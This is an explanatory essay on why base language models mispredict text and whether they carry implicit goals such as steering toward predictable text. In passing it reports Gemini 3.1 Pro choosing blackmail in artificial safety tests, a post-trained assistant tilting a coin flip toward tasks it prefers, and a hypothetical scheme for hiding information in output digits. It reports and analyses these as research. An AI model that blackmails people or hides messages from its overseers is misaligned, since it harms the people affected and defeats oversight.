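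A network of width 1 has only one number for each token. Coffee and water are equally likely in context A and less likely than tea, so to match context A the network must give them the same number. It then predicts that they are equally likely in every context, so it cannot match context B, where their probabilities differ.

The general rule depends on the rank of a table, which is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A table of logits has rank at most d. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from all the entries in each row, with a separate constant for each row, and this raises the rank by at most 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if d is smaller than the rank of the true table minus 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context. The table of log-probabilities in the example has rank 3,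 so the network needs a width of at least 2. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while models with several billion parameters typically have a width of 4,096.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state with two dimensions is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. In two dimensions, the tokens can be arranged as points on a circle. A hidden state that points at one token makes that token the most likely, and a longer hidden state raises its probability. The network has much less control over how the remaining probability is divided, because the token's neighbours on the circle get more than tokens on the far side. A bottleneck in width could therefore distort the tail of the distribution while leaving the top choice well calibrated.

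Zucchet and colleagues prove that a width of 2k is enough to represent any set of contexts that each have k equally likely next tokens, so a width of 4,096 can handle 2,048 equally likely tokens. The proof assumes that the rest of the network produces ideal hidden states, and a real network would need to be wider.

### Does the bottleneck still bind?

The softmax bottleneck seems to limit small models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that in models with a hidden dimension below about 1,000, the hidden states tend to degenerate late in pretraining, and performance falls as a result.

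*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for larger models. Izzo took about 84,000 short strings from the public training text of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a table of rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, choosing the hidden states and token numbers freely. This table matched the counts far better than any of the trained models, including the one with 12 billion parameters. Width was therefore not the main obstacle to matching the counts, at least on these strings. A table covering all of the roughly 300 billion predictions in Pythia's training might need a higher rank.

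Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, report that tables of logits from many modern models have low approximate rank. But this describes the models' output, and human text could have a higher rank.

### What training fails to pass on

A network may also fail to learn probabilities that it can express. After each prediction, training computes an error signal with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The output layer compresses this signal to d numbers before passing it to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that the discarded part of the signal was 95% to 99% as long as the whole in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. The discarded and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to the length of the whole, and the surviving part is still about 14% to 31% as long as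 the original signal.

To measure how the output layer's rank affects learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters. All had a width of 4,096, but their output layers had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. Even doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 helped. But a lower rank also limits what a model can express, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect on learning.

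In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is a single symbol repeated, so a model only has to copy the previous token. They prove that a transformer can express this rule for a vocabulary of any size, yet a network of width 576 learned it only when the vocabulary was small enough. With 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked, although each symbol appeared in the training data about 300 times on average. That vocabulary was 228 times the network's width, compared with 12 times in the 2-billion-parameter models, so the failure may be much milder in practice. The experiment still shows that an error can persist even when its correction is easy to express, lowers the loss greatly and concerns ordinary training text. Being hard to learn therefore has to count as a separate condition from being hard to represent.

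Another limit comes from the training text, which shows only one next token each time a context occurs. Zucchet and colleagues used artificial text with known probabilities to train small transformers either on single next tokens, as usual, or on the full distribution. Training on the full distribution greatly improved predictions in contexts with many possible next words, but made almost no difference where only one word could follow. Widening the hidden state had the same pattern of effects. More parameters or longer training helped in both kinds of context.

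### Learning when no available model is right

In statistics, a set of models is misspecified if it doesn't contain the true distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what next-token training does in this case. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution P of whole texts and the model's distribution Q:

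D² = Σ (√P(text) − √Q(text))²

If the set of models that training chooses from contains the true distribution, the trained model's error shrinks as the number of training texts grows, and the bound on that error does not get worse for longer texts. If the set does not contain the true distribution, the trained model can be much worse than the best model in the set. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some model in the set has an error of at most ε², but training with log loss picks one whose error is at least proportional to ε² × H, up to a ceiling, where H is the length of the text.

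A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the texts are 1,000 tokens long and training has to choose between two models:

- Model A is perfect except on 1 text in 10,000, where it loses an extra 2 nats per token. Its average extra loss is 0.2 nats per text.
- Model B loses an extra 0.0001 nats per token on every text, or 0.1 nats per text.

Model B has lower log loss, but model A's output differs from the true distribution by only about 0.01% of the probability, while model B's could differ by up to 22%, by Pinsker's inequality. Next-token training can therefore select a model that is slightly wrong everywhere over one that is almost always right.

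Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid an error factor proportional to sequence length in the worst case. Another way of choosing a model avoids this factor but requires impractical computation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the dependence on length, even for a simple class of models.

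The theory could explain why sampled text gets worse with length without appealing to a goal. But it concerns worst cases and doesn't show that real language models are misspecified in this way. It also doesn't predict whether long texts will become too predictable or too unpredictable.

### Prompts that end inside a token

One departure outside the training data has an unusually clear cause. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model the prompt "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model gave the token "g" a probability of only 0.2%.

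The tokenizer normally encodes "processing" as a single token, but it splits the unfinished "processin" into "process" and "in". In training, "g" therefore never follows those two tokens. Its low probability is correct as a prediction about tokens and wrong only as a prediction about text, which is what the user wanted.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) calls this tokenization bias and defines it as a case where

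P(next character | text so far) ≠ P(next character | tokens of the text so far)

For example, suppose a language has only the letters A and B, and A follows A 60% of the time. If the tokenizer merges AA into one token, a single A token is never followed by another A. After a single A token, a perfectly trained model would then give A a probability of zero instead of 60%.

English prompts usually avoid the problem by ending with a complete word, but this doesn't always help in other languages or in code. Xu and colleagues found that, depending on the tokenizer, 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fall inside a token. They asked models to repeat a passage and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The Llama-3.1-8B base model continued code correctly 99% of the time when that beginning ended at a token boundary, but only 5% of the time when it ended inside a token. Larger models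 did no better and often did worse, perhaps because they had learned the tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly.

The exact correction is to consider every valid sequence of tokens that covers the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end:

P(next text | prompt) = total probability of the sequences that continue with that text / total probability of all the sequences

After "natural language", the model gives the single token "processing" a probability of 0.788, and "process" followed by "in" a probability of 0.0000135. If we count only these two possibilities, the chance that "g" comes after "natural language processin" is more than 99.99%.

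ByteSampler, a method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, makes this correction by building a tree of the possible sequences. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B to 100% in Chinese, German and code. Token healing, a simpler method that removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model regenerate that text, reached only 83% in German. Removing one token is not always enough. For example, removing "in" from "processin" leaves "process", which is still only part of the token "processing".

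### Sorting the departures

The table sorts the main departures by the condition that lets each one persist. It leaves out mode collapse, which mostly appears after pretraining, and false statements about facts that appear only once in the training data, which a calibrated model would also produce.

| Departure | Why it survives | Direction of error | Change with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sentences | Each correction barely lowers the loss | Real text too improbable, garbled text too probable | More data helps, then levels off |
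| Contexts with many possible next words | Hard to represent and learn | Probability too evenly spread | Improves, but never fully |
| Drift in sampled text | Hard to learn; unfamiliar contexts | Too unpredictable on average | Little change in prose, faster improvement in code |
| Confidence before a chain of thought | Hard to learn | Underconfident | Little change from 4 to 14 billion parameters |
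| Pull of words in the context | Unusual prompts | Towards those words, though an excess is unproven | Weaker for false statements, stronger for random words |
| Loops | Unfamiliar contexts, often created by decoding | Towards repetition | No clear trend |
| Undertrained tokens | Almost absent from the training text | Token too improbable when the prompt calls for it | Depends on the match between tokenizer and corpus |
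| Prompts that end inside a token | Token sequence absent from the training text | Away from the obvious completion | Same or worse |

Each departure can be explained by one of these limits, but the evidence is stronger for some explanations than for others. The explanation for prompts that end inside a token predicts a correction, and that correction works. The explanation for undertrained tokens predicts that training the model on the same data as its tokenizer should help, and the comparison of Pythia with OLMo is consistent with this. Nobody has tested the explanations of loops and of the pull of context words as cleanly.

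The condition about unfamiliar contexts is also easy to apply too broadly. Almost any long prompt is new, so one could cite this condition to excuse any error after finding it. Unfamiliar contexts don't always cause errors, either. Zucchet and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 base models and found rare contexts on which the small model closely agreed with the large one, because both could copy from earlier in the text. A convincing explanation has to identify what is missing from the training data and show that supplying it, or working around it, removes the error.

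### Do the errors point the same way?

A goal of writing predictable text would explain loops but not the drift towards unpredictable text under plain sampling, while a preference for disorder would explain the drift but not the loops. The effect of a prompt that ends inside a token depends on where the tokenizer divides a word, which is hard to connect with any goal. Even limits of the same kind can have different effects. In Godey and Artzi's artificial language, the compressed error signal made models repeat too little.

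Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. They suggest that strange mistakes by AI assistants, such as miscounting the letters in a word, mostly result from limited ability. This hypothesis concerns post-trained models, but the same distinction applies to base models. An odd error is evidence of a goal only if it serves some purpose better than an ordinary mistake would.

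### Objections

The common name for this view, "limited capacity", describes only part of the evidence. Izzo's table shows that the Pythia models could have been much closer to the counts without a wider output layer. Singletons reflect limited data, and showing a single token for each context limits feedback. A prompt that ends inside a token exposes a mismatch between text and tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues describe cases in which a better model is available but training does not arrive at it. A defender can accept all this, since the argument requires only limits of some kind. But "limits" then becomes a loose category, and each limit requires its own evidence.

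A more serious objection is that several departures hardly shrink as models grow, as they should if they are limits. Some of this persistence is expected, because prose contains many rare patterns and larger models fit their tokenizers more closely.

But in the larger models Izzo tested, the remaining error was largely systematic. Izzo compared Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights and training data order. In the two larger sizes, the runs agreed with each other better than with the corpus counts. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more than from the corpus counts. Both a fixed limit of the network or training method and a goal that emerges in every run would produce systematic error, so its persistence at scale does not favour either explanation.

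Separate causes can also produce the same tendency. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models spread probability "too uniformly" over possible texts. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models gave probability to words that could not come next. Izzo found the same pattern in strings that occur at least 10,000 times but have many possible continuations. One of these, a fragment of Java code that ends just before a variable name, appeared 14,151 times. The largest Pythia model's prediction had an entropy of 6.91 nats, compared with 5.74 for the actual frequencies in the corpus, and the total variation distance between the two was 0.79. The first 64 positions make up only 3% of Pythia's 2,048-token training windows, so training may have done little to improve the model's predictions on short prompts like this one.

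The departures can share a tendency without a common goal, because a model that lacks information lowers its log loss by spreading probability more evenly. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of context. In one, the next token is "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%, and in the other the percentages are reversed. The best prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, although the true entropy in each context is only 0.325 nats. A model could fail to distinguish the contexts because it has too little data, too narrow a network or too little training.

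The departures could also share a mechanism without sharing a goal, since an attention head can copy in many situations without pursuing anything. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines whether the influence of context words comes from many narrow circuits or from attention heads that serve many kinds of question. It reports that Niu and colleagues noticed overlap between the sets of heads for different kinds of question.

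The 50/50 prediction is perfectly calibrated, so lack of information does not by itself explain the drift in sampled text. But several departures do share a direction, so the premise about direction needs to be narrower. It can be defended as the claim that the departures share no direction beyond the even spread that log loss produces when a model lacks information.

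## The case for an implicit objective

One can describe any set of errors as a goal after the fact. Saying that a looping model has the objective of repeating itself, for example, only redescribes the loops. An implicit objective has to predict departures that nobody has looked for yet, and the same objective has to apply in stories, code and news reports. There must also be cases where a model predicts less accurately than it could and its output meets the objective better as a result.

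Predictable text is the most discussed candidate. Let P(x) be the true probability of token x, and let F(x) be the total entropy of the rest of the text if x comes next. A model with this goal might give x a probability proportional to

P(x) × e^(−β × F(x))

where β is the strength of the goal. Suppose β is 0.01 and one token leads to a continuation with 50 nats less entropy than another. The model then overrates the first token relative to the second by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. One could therefore measure β on one kind of text and use it to predict the errors on another. If each kind of text needed a different β, the goal would explain very little.

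The formula resembles Cao and colleagues' adjustment for drift, which improves a model's predictions of human text. A model that had learned that adjustment might seem to prefer predictable text when it was only more accurate. A test for a goal therefore has to compare the model with the true frequencies rather than another model.

### Three ways to look ahead

Claims that language models "plan" can mean several things. The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes between thinking about later tokens, computing for later tokens, and choosing a token for its consequences.

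Suppose many texts contain the words "The animal in the next cage is". In 40% of them, the next words are "a tiger". In the other 60%, the next word is "an", followed equally often by "elephant", "ostrich", "orangutan" or "iguana". To predict the article well, a model has to estimate which animal is coming. If the word "trunk" has just appeared, for example, "an" should become more probable. Estimating a later token in this way improves the prediction of the next one, so ordinary training rewards it.

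Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this kind of lookahead in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Internal features representing "accountant" were active before the models produced the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly favoured "a", amplifying the features fivefold made "an" more likely. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

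These experiments used instruction-tuned models. Base versions with at least 1.7 billion parameters were slightly better at choosing "an", but Hanna and Ameisen did not trace the features in those versions. They call the behaviour planning because the representation of a later word shapes the words before it. But if "accountant" is likely to follow, "an" is also the most accurate prediction, so this planning requires no goal beyond accurate prediction. The planning is also short-range. When the models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit the rhyme.

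A network can compute for later tokens because it can reuse results from earlier positions. Training adjusts those earlier computations to improve all the later predictions that use them. At the word "cage", for example, a network might retrieve facts about zoos that become useful only several sentences later. Because its capacity is limited, this might make its prediction of the next word slightly worse.

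*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this pre-caching. The alternative, which it calls the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that a model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. A network learned pre-caching on an artificial task. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained more of the results, though pre-caching became more important as models grew. Informal experiments in the 2023 post point the same way. They compared four ordinary models with four in which training could not adjust earlier computations to help later predictions. The restriction barely mattered at 117 million parameters but did more harm in larger models, up to 1.5 billion. The post gives no figures for these results.

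Choosing a token for its consequences is different from representing later tokens or doing computation that helps predict them. After "a", the next word is certain to be "tiger", whereas after "an" it could be any of four animals. A model that favored predictable text would give "a" more than 40% because "a" makes the next word easier to predict, while a model that ignored this effect would not. Only choosing tokens for their consequences would be an implicit objective, and evidence that models represent or compute for later tokens does not establish that they do this.

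### From prediction to action

The most developed argument for a drive towards predictable text comes from active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. In this theory, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense, and it can reduce its errors by changing either its predictions or the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is therefore surprising, so the creature puts on a coat. On this view, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) compares how organisms learn to predict their sensations with how language models learn to predict text.

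Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models are an unusual case of active inference. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining reduces prediction error by changing the model's predictions, as perception does in an organism.
2. The model's output changes the world. People publish it, carry out plans it contains, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it.
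3. Some of these changes reach the text on which developers train later models.
4. As this loop becomes faster and carries more text, models will also reduce their prediction error by making the world more like their predictions.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is also plausible, since text from ChatGPT is now common on the web. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Kulveit is less confident about the later steps. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, rates the claim that models act on the world as "borderline obvious", expresses moderate confidence that the loop is closing, and calls the predicted effects speculative. It also warns against concluding that a model would want anything, because feedback between a model and its training text could make the two converge without any intention.

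One difficulty is that the creature with the coat has two sets of expectations. It may correctly predict that it is about to get cold, but it acts because it also has a fixed expectation of 37°C. *Math for AI safety* explains that active inference measures the surprise of future observations against this fixed expectation, not against the ordinary prediction. A base model has no obvious equivalent. Surprising training text changes its predictions. The earlier post lists such fixed expectations among the differences between active inference and the usual account of language models.

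*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on retraining. It treats each token a model writes as a claim about which world best fits the context, and proposes that, over many tokens, models gravitate towards worlds that are tractable for them to model. The proposal involves no reward or utility function separate from prediction.

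The post also defines actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that is more likely to be true if the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it will happen whatever the predictor does.

These definitions make it possible to discuss goals without a reward, but they are too broad. When a model continues "Once upon a", it gives "time" a high probability, and the word appears only if the model writes it. By the post's definition, "the next word will be 'time'" is therefore a goal, even in a perfectly calibrated model. Only the claim that models are pulled towards tractable worlds could distinguish an implicit objective from accurate prediction.

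The post's main evidence for this pull is the behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in safety tests. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial but still behaved unethically in about 25% of such cases. In one, it reasoned that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post infers that the model chose the most coherent continuation and had no stable preference about the outcome. But an accurate predictor would also expect an obvious set-up for blackmail to lead to blackmail, so the example doesn't show that ease of prediction had any additional effect. Gemini has also been post-trained, and the post attributes much of the self-prediction it describes to that stage of training.

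### Training on text from earlier models

The retraining loop is the one route by which a base model's predictions could affect its successors' training. Kulveit and colleagues describe three forms of it. A model's published output can enter the next model's corpus, developers can fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model can learn continuously from its own output and people's responses.

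In the earlier post's example, a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula, and people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. If the next model finds the same computation, training reinforces it because it now predicts more of the corpus.

Suppose two explanations of the formula, A and B, are equally common, and a model mistakenly gives A a probability of 60%. If the model's output makes up 30% of the next corpus and the rest is human text, A's share rises to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60%, or 53%. A perfectly calibrated successor would then give A 53%, because the first model's error moved the corpus toward its own prediction. If every new model overrates A by 10 percentage points and human writers remain evenly divided, A's share settles at about 54%.

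This feedback doesn't favour predictable text in particular, since B would have spread instead if the first model had assigned too much probability to B. Training compares different predictions of one corpus, not the different corpora that earlier models might have produced, so it doesn't reward a model for making its successor's task easier.

Continuous learning would close the loop more tightly, but log loss alone would still not reward steering. Suppose a model trains on unedited samples of its own text. If θ is any of the numbers inside the network, and Q(x) is the probability the model gives to text x, the average push on θ is

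Σ Q(x) × ∂ log Q(x)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ Q(x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each sample pushes the model to make that text more likely, but on average the pushes cancel. Individual updates still add random drift, and selection by people can add a direction. A preference for easy text would need a further cause, such as users who republish only the clearest answers.

Steering might also persist without any update rewarding it. A model whose output led to easy training text would make small errors and therefore change little, while other models kept changing, so models of the first kind might remain after many rounds. This fits the earlier post's picture of a model and a world that influence each other. But it requires much of the same model to survive from one round to the next, and Kulveit and colleagues make similarity between successive models a condition for closing the loop.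 When developers train a new base model from random starting weights, only the text carries over from the previous round.

Calibration is also a weaker standard when a model predicts its own text. If the model correctly recognises that it is the source of the text, then whether it gives "a" a probability of 40% or 90%, "a" will appear that often. Both predictions would be calibrated, so some other tendency has to determine which one the model makes. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises this self-reference problem and reports that larger models often recognise that they are generating text, because such text drifts from human writing. A commenter doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models.

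### Why log loss does not reward steering

The main objection to an implicit drive towards predictable text follows from the way base models train. For a text of two tokens, the expected loss is

L = average of [−log Q(x₁) − log Q(x₂ | x₁)], over texts in the corpus

The corpus supplies the first token, x₁, regardless of what the model predicted, so the model's prediction of x₁ doesn't affect which second token it has to predict. Each term in the loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, so the best predictor of each next token is also the best predictor of the whole text. The same holds for texts of any length.

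In the zoo example, suppose a model gives "a" 50% instead of 40%. Its average loss on the article rises by 0.020 nats. Its average loss on the animal's name stays at 0.832 nats, because 60% of the real texts still continue with "an". When the model generates its own text, the average entropy of the name falls from 0.832 to 0.693 nats. A predictability-seeking model would benefit from this drop in entropy, but the training loss does not include it.

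A model could also steer by hiding information in one prediction for use in a later one. A comment on the 2023 post describes a system that must predict the tenth number in the Fibonacci sequence, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. If the part that makes the second prediction can't work out the sequence alone, the first part could write 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. The second part could then add 34 to 55. Training would not produce this trick, because the corpus contains a plain 55. The first part would be penalised for the extra digits, and the second part would receive 55 without the hidden 34.

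Limited capacity complicates the argument but doesn't reverse it. A small network can't match every probability, so it may predict some tokens less well to predict others better. It makes this kind of trade-off when it uses computation at one token to help predict later ones. But it still gives up accuracy on one real token to gain accuracy on other real tokens, and nothing rewards it for making the later tokens easier to predict.

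The objection describes only what training rewards. According to the 2023 post, a network could still acquire some other goal by accident, and that goal could survive if it rarely affected predictions. The objection also doesn't cover post-training that scores whole responses. That kind of training rewards steering, because an early token can raise the reward by leading to a better ending.

### A rare token followed by an easy string

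A thought experiment shows how an implicit objective of producing predictable text would change a model's predictions. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in a corpus. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times, and the odd token "~!@" follows it once, then the letter "a" repeated over and over. If the rest of the context gives no clue about which comes next, a calibrated model gives "~!@" a probability of 0.01% after "this". A model with the implicit objective would give it a higher probability, because almost every token after it is certain.

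If ordinary text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, the next 50 tokens have 125 nats, compared with almost none for the string of "a"s. Raising the probability of "~!@" to 1% would therefore lower the expected entropy of the model's own continuation by about 1.2 nats, while raising the training loss by only 0.0095 nats for each use of "this". A model that gave equal weight to entropy and training loss would raise the probability, but training minimizes only the loss.

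With a weaker drive (β = 0.01), the model would overrate "~!@" by a factor of only about 3.5, giving it a probability of 0.035%. Checking whether "~!@" had become the model's top choice would miss this, so the test has to measure the probabilities.

Models also misjudge rare tokens for other reasons, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. A fair version would plant many rare tokens that lead to predictable text in an artificial corpus and pair each with an equally rare token that leads to varied text. If a model overestimated the probability of both kinds equally, the cause would be a general error on rare tokens. If it had an implicit objective favouring predictable text, it would overestimate the first kind more, and the gap should grow with the difference in entropy between the paired tokens' continuations.

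### Simulators, shoggoths and operating systems

An implicit objective would have to belong to the network itself, not just to a character in the text it writes. The simulator view, which Marks and colleagues credit to janus and others, separates the two by comparing the network to the laws of physics and the characters to people who live under those laws. A base model can continue a tyrant's speech and a rebel's reply without sharing either speaker's aims. Its output can still be harmful, because a consequence-blind model that accurately predicts a power-seeking character will write power-seeking plans, according to the 2023 post.

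Marks and colleagues place such views on a scale by how much agency they give the network, meaning preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. In the "operating system" view, at the low end, the network only runs the simulation. In the "shoggoth" view, at the high end, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the assistant's character as a mask. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The "router" view falls between them and adds a simple mechanism that selects characters. If developers trained an assistant to hold users' attention, a router might keep changing characters until one succeeded, even though no character had that aim.

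Most of this debate concerns assistants. Marks and colleagues say that people usually regard base models as predictors without agency, but they mention an extreme view in which even a base model is an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends. The views lead to different expectations about base models:

| View | Expected tilt in a base model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Operating system or simulator | None beyond errors from limited data, capacity and training |
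| Router | None, because the mechanism develops in post-training |
| Extreme shoggoth | Towards an unknown goal, perhaps only in rare situations |
| Active inference | Towards the model's own earlier predictions, growing as more of its output returns in training |
| Self-prediction | Towards continuations that are easy to model |

The extreme shoggoth view is the hardest to test, because an unknown goal that acts only in rare situations is compatible with almost any result. Marks and colleagues found that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically assigned about 50% probability to each side of a coin, even when the flip decided between a pleasant task and a harmful one. But a defender of the view could reply that the goal concerned something else.

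A tilt could also come from the story. Marks and colleagues note that a network may simulate an author or a plot as well as the characters. If a novel has built towards its hero's lucky escape for 300 pages, a coin flip that decides the hero's fate will probably land in the hero's favour. A base model that expects this is predicting the author correctly. Finding a preference in the network itself requires a text where neither the plot nor the author gives a reason to favour one outcome.

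## Experiments on whether base models steer their text

An author usually has little reason to prefer one side of a fair coin, so a coin flip is a simple test for a preference in the network itself. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues used this test to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic assistant, with its base model.

### A coin flip that decides a task

One experiment used a user's message that set one task for heads and another for tails, and stopped just before the result of the coin flip. In the published example, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to find the amount of toxic chemicals that would do the most harm in a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Post-training mostly teaches a model to write the assistant's replies, but here the model's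 preference affected how it continued the user's message.

Anthropic had already measured which tasks the assistant preferred. Marks and colleagues paired each of five favourite tasks with each of five least favourite tasks. They used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, giving 50 prompts. Swapping the sides cancels out any preference for the word "heads". They rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to 1, which turns the 88% in the example into 99%. Across the 50 prompts, the assistant gave substantially more probability to the outcome it preferred. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

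Marks and colleagues offer three readings of the assistant's behaviour. The network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. It may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including the words it writes for other people. They think the result does little to distinguish these readings. All three attribute the preference to post-training, so none implies that the base model has a preference, although it could still have preferences unrelated to these tasks.

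### An earlier test with toxic answers

In 2022, two researchers ran a similar test on OpenAI's models, using more than 1,000 prompts that asked the model to pick between two answers with equal probability. One answer might contain insults and conspiracy theories, and the other a polite offer of help. Each answer had a neutral label, such as A or B, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of the labels.

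On average, the base GPT-3 models gave the two labels almost equal probabilities. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, gave the toxic answer's label a lower probability than the other label. When both answers were toxic or both were harmless, the InstructGPT models also gave the labels almost equal probabilities.

The researchers first took this as evidence that the InstructGPT models anticipated the text after the label, but later realised that a model looking only one token ahead could behave the same way. The label "A" appeared beside toxic text in the prompt, so a model might avoid the letter because of that association alone. The same explanation could apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5, since "tails" appeared beside the harmful task. But such an association would create a false sign of steering, so it does not undermine the nearly even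 results from the base models.

The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so the effective sample was smaller than the number of prompts, and the researchers advised readers to treat their error bars as too narrow. They had also assumed that OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained most of them on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had given top ratings. Selecting whole responses in this way may therefore be enough to produce the avoidance without reinforcement learning.

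The researchers planned a follow-up to distinguish anticipation from association. In some prompts, the label alone would be a complete reply, while in others the model would also have to recite the chosen answer. A model that anticipated the toxic words should avoid the label more when it would have to recite the answer. Any such test also has to rule out accurate prediction as the explanation. If the AI in a dialogue is described as never saying anything offensive, a good predictor will avoid a label that leads to an insult. The researchers agreed that this would not be evidence of looking ahead for its own sake.

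### How much models compute for later tokens

A model can use anticipation to steer its text only if it computes something about what will follow. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* measures how much a network gains from computation at one token that helps only with later ones. The study compared ordinary training with a restricted version that trains the computation at each position only on the error in predicting the next token.

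The clearest result comes from an artificial task. At each step, a small network received a random number x and a switch. It had to output x if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so the best strategy is to compute each one when its number arrives and store it.

The ordinary network learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so each stored value had about a 90% chance of never being used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the restricted network and 1.26 for always answering zero. Training can therefore produce computation that doesn't help the current prediction and probably won't help a later one.

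The restriction mattered much less for ordinary language. The study trained versions of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Restricted training | 3.40 |
| Trained only on the next token, using the ordinary network's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 nats, and restricted training lost only about 6% of that benefit. Most of the information the network used from earlier positions had already been computed for the predictions there. In Pythia models given further training of both kinds, the gap between the two grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so results from the smallest models may understate how much large ones prepare for later predictions.

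The third version could not lower its loss by helping later predictions, because another network supplied the earlier states. Its loss was 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary network's, which estimates how much accuracy the ordinary network loses at each token by helping with later ones. If the ordinary network had also been losing accuracy by steering, the third version should have recovered some of that accuracy too. This puts only a loose limit on steering, because a substantial change to one prediction may raise the expected loss by only 0.02 nats. In the zoo example, raising the probability of "a" from 40% to 50% increases it by about that much.

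### Planning in newer models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They counted a case as planning only if the model had an internal feature that represented a later token and affected the tokens leading up to it. Suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

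They applied this test to 60 short programming problems that the tuned model could solve. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and the rest fitted neither label clearly. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned.

The base model could plan too, but sometimes it planned for the wrong token. One problem asked for the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model. The comparison covers only a few problems, all chosen because the tuned model succeeded on them.

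Hanna and Ameisen found a task on which base models looked ahead less successfully. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", because one dog remains. The base versions of Qwen3 usually chose "are", although they could work out the number. Only the tuned versions came to choose "is" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen mention a possible reason, which they credit to Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. In pretraining, the corpus supplies the correct verb even if the model predicted the wrong one, so the model never continues from its own mistake. Training on a model's own output might put more pressure on it to plan.

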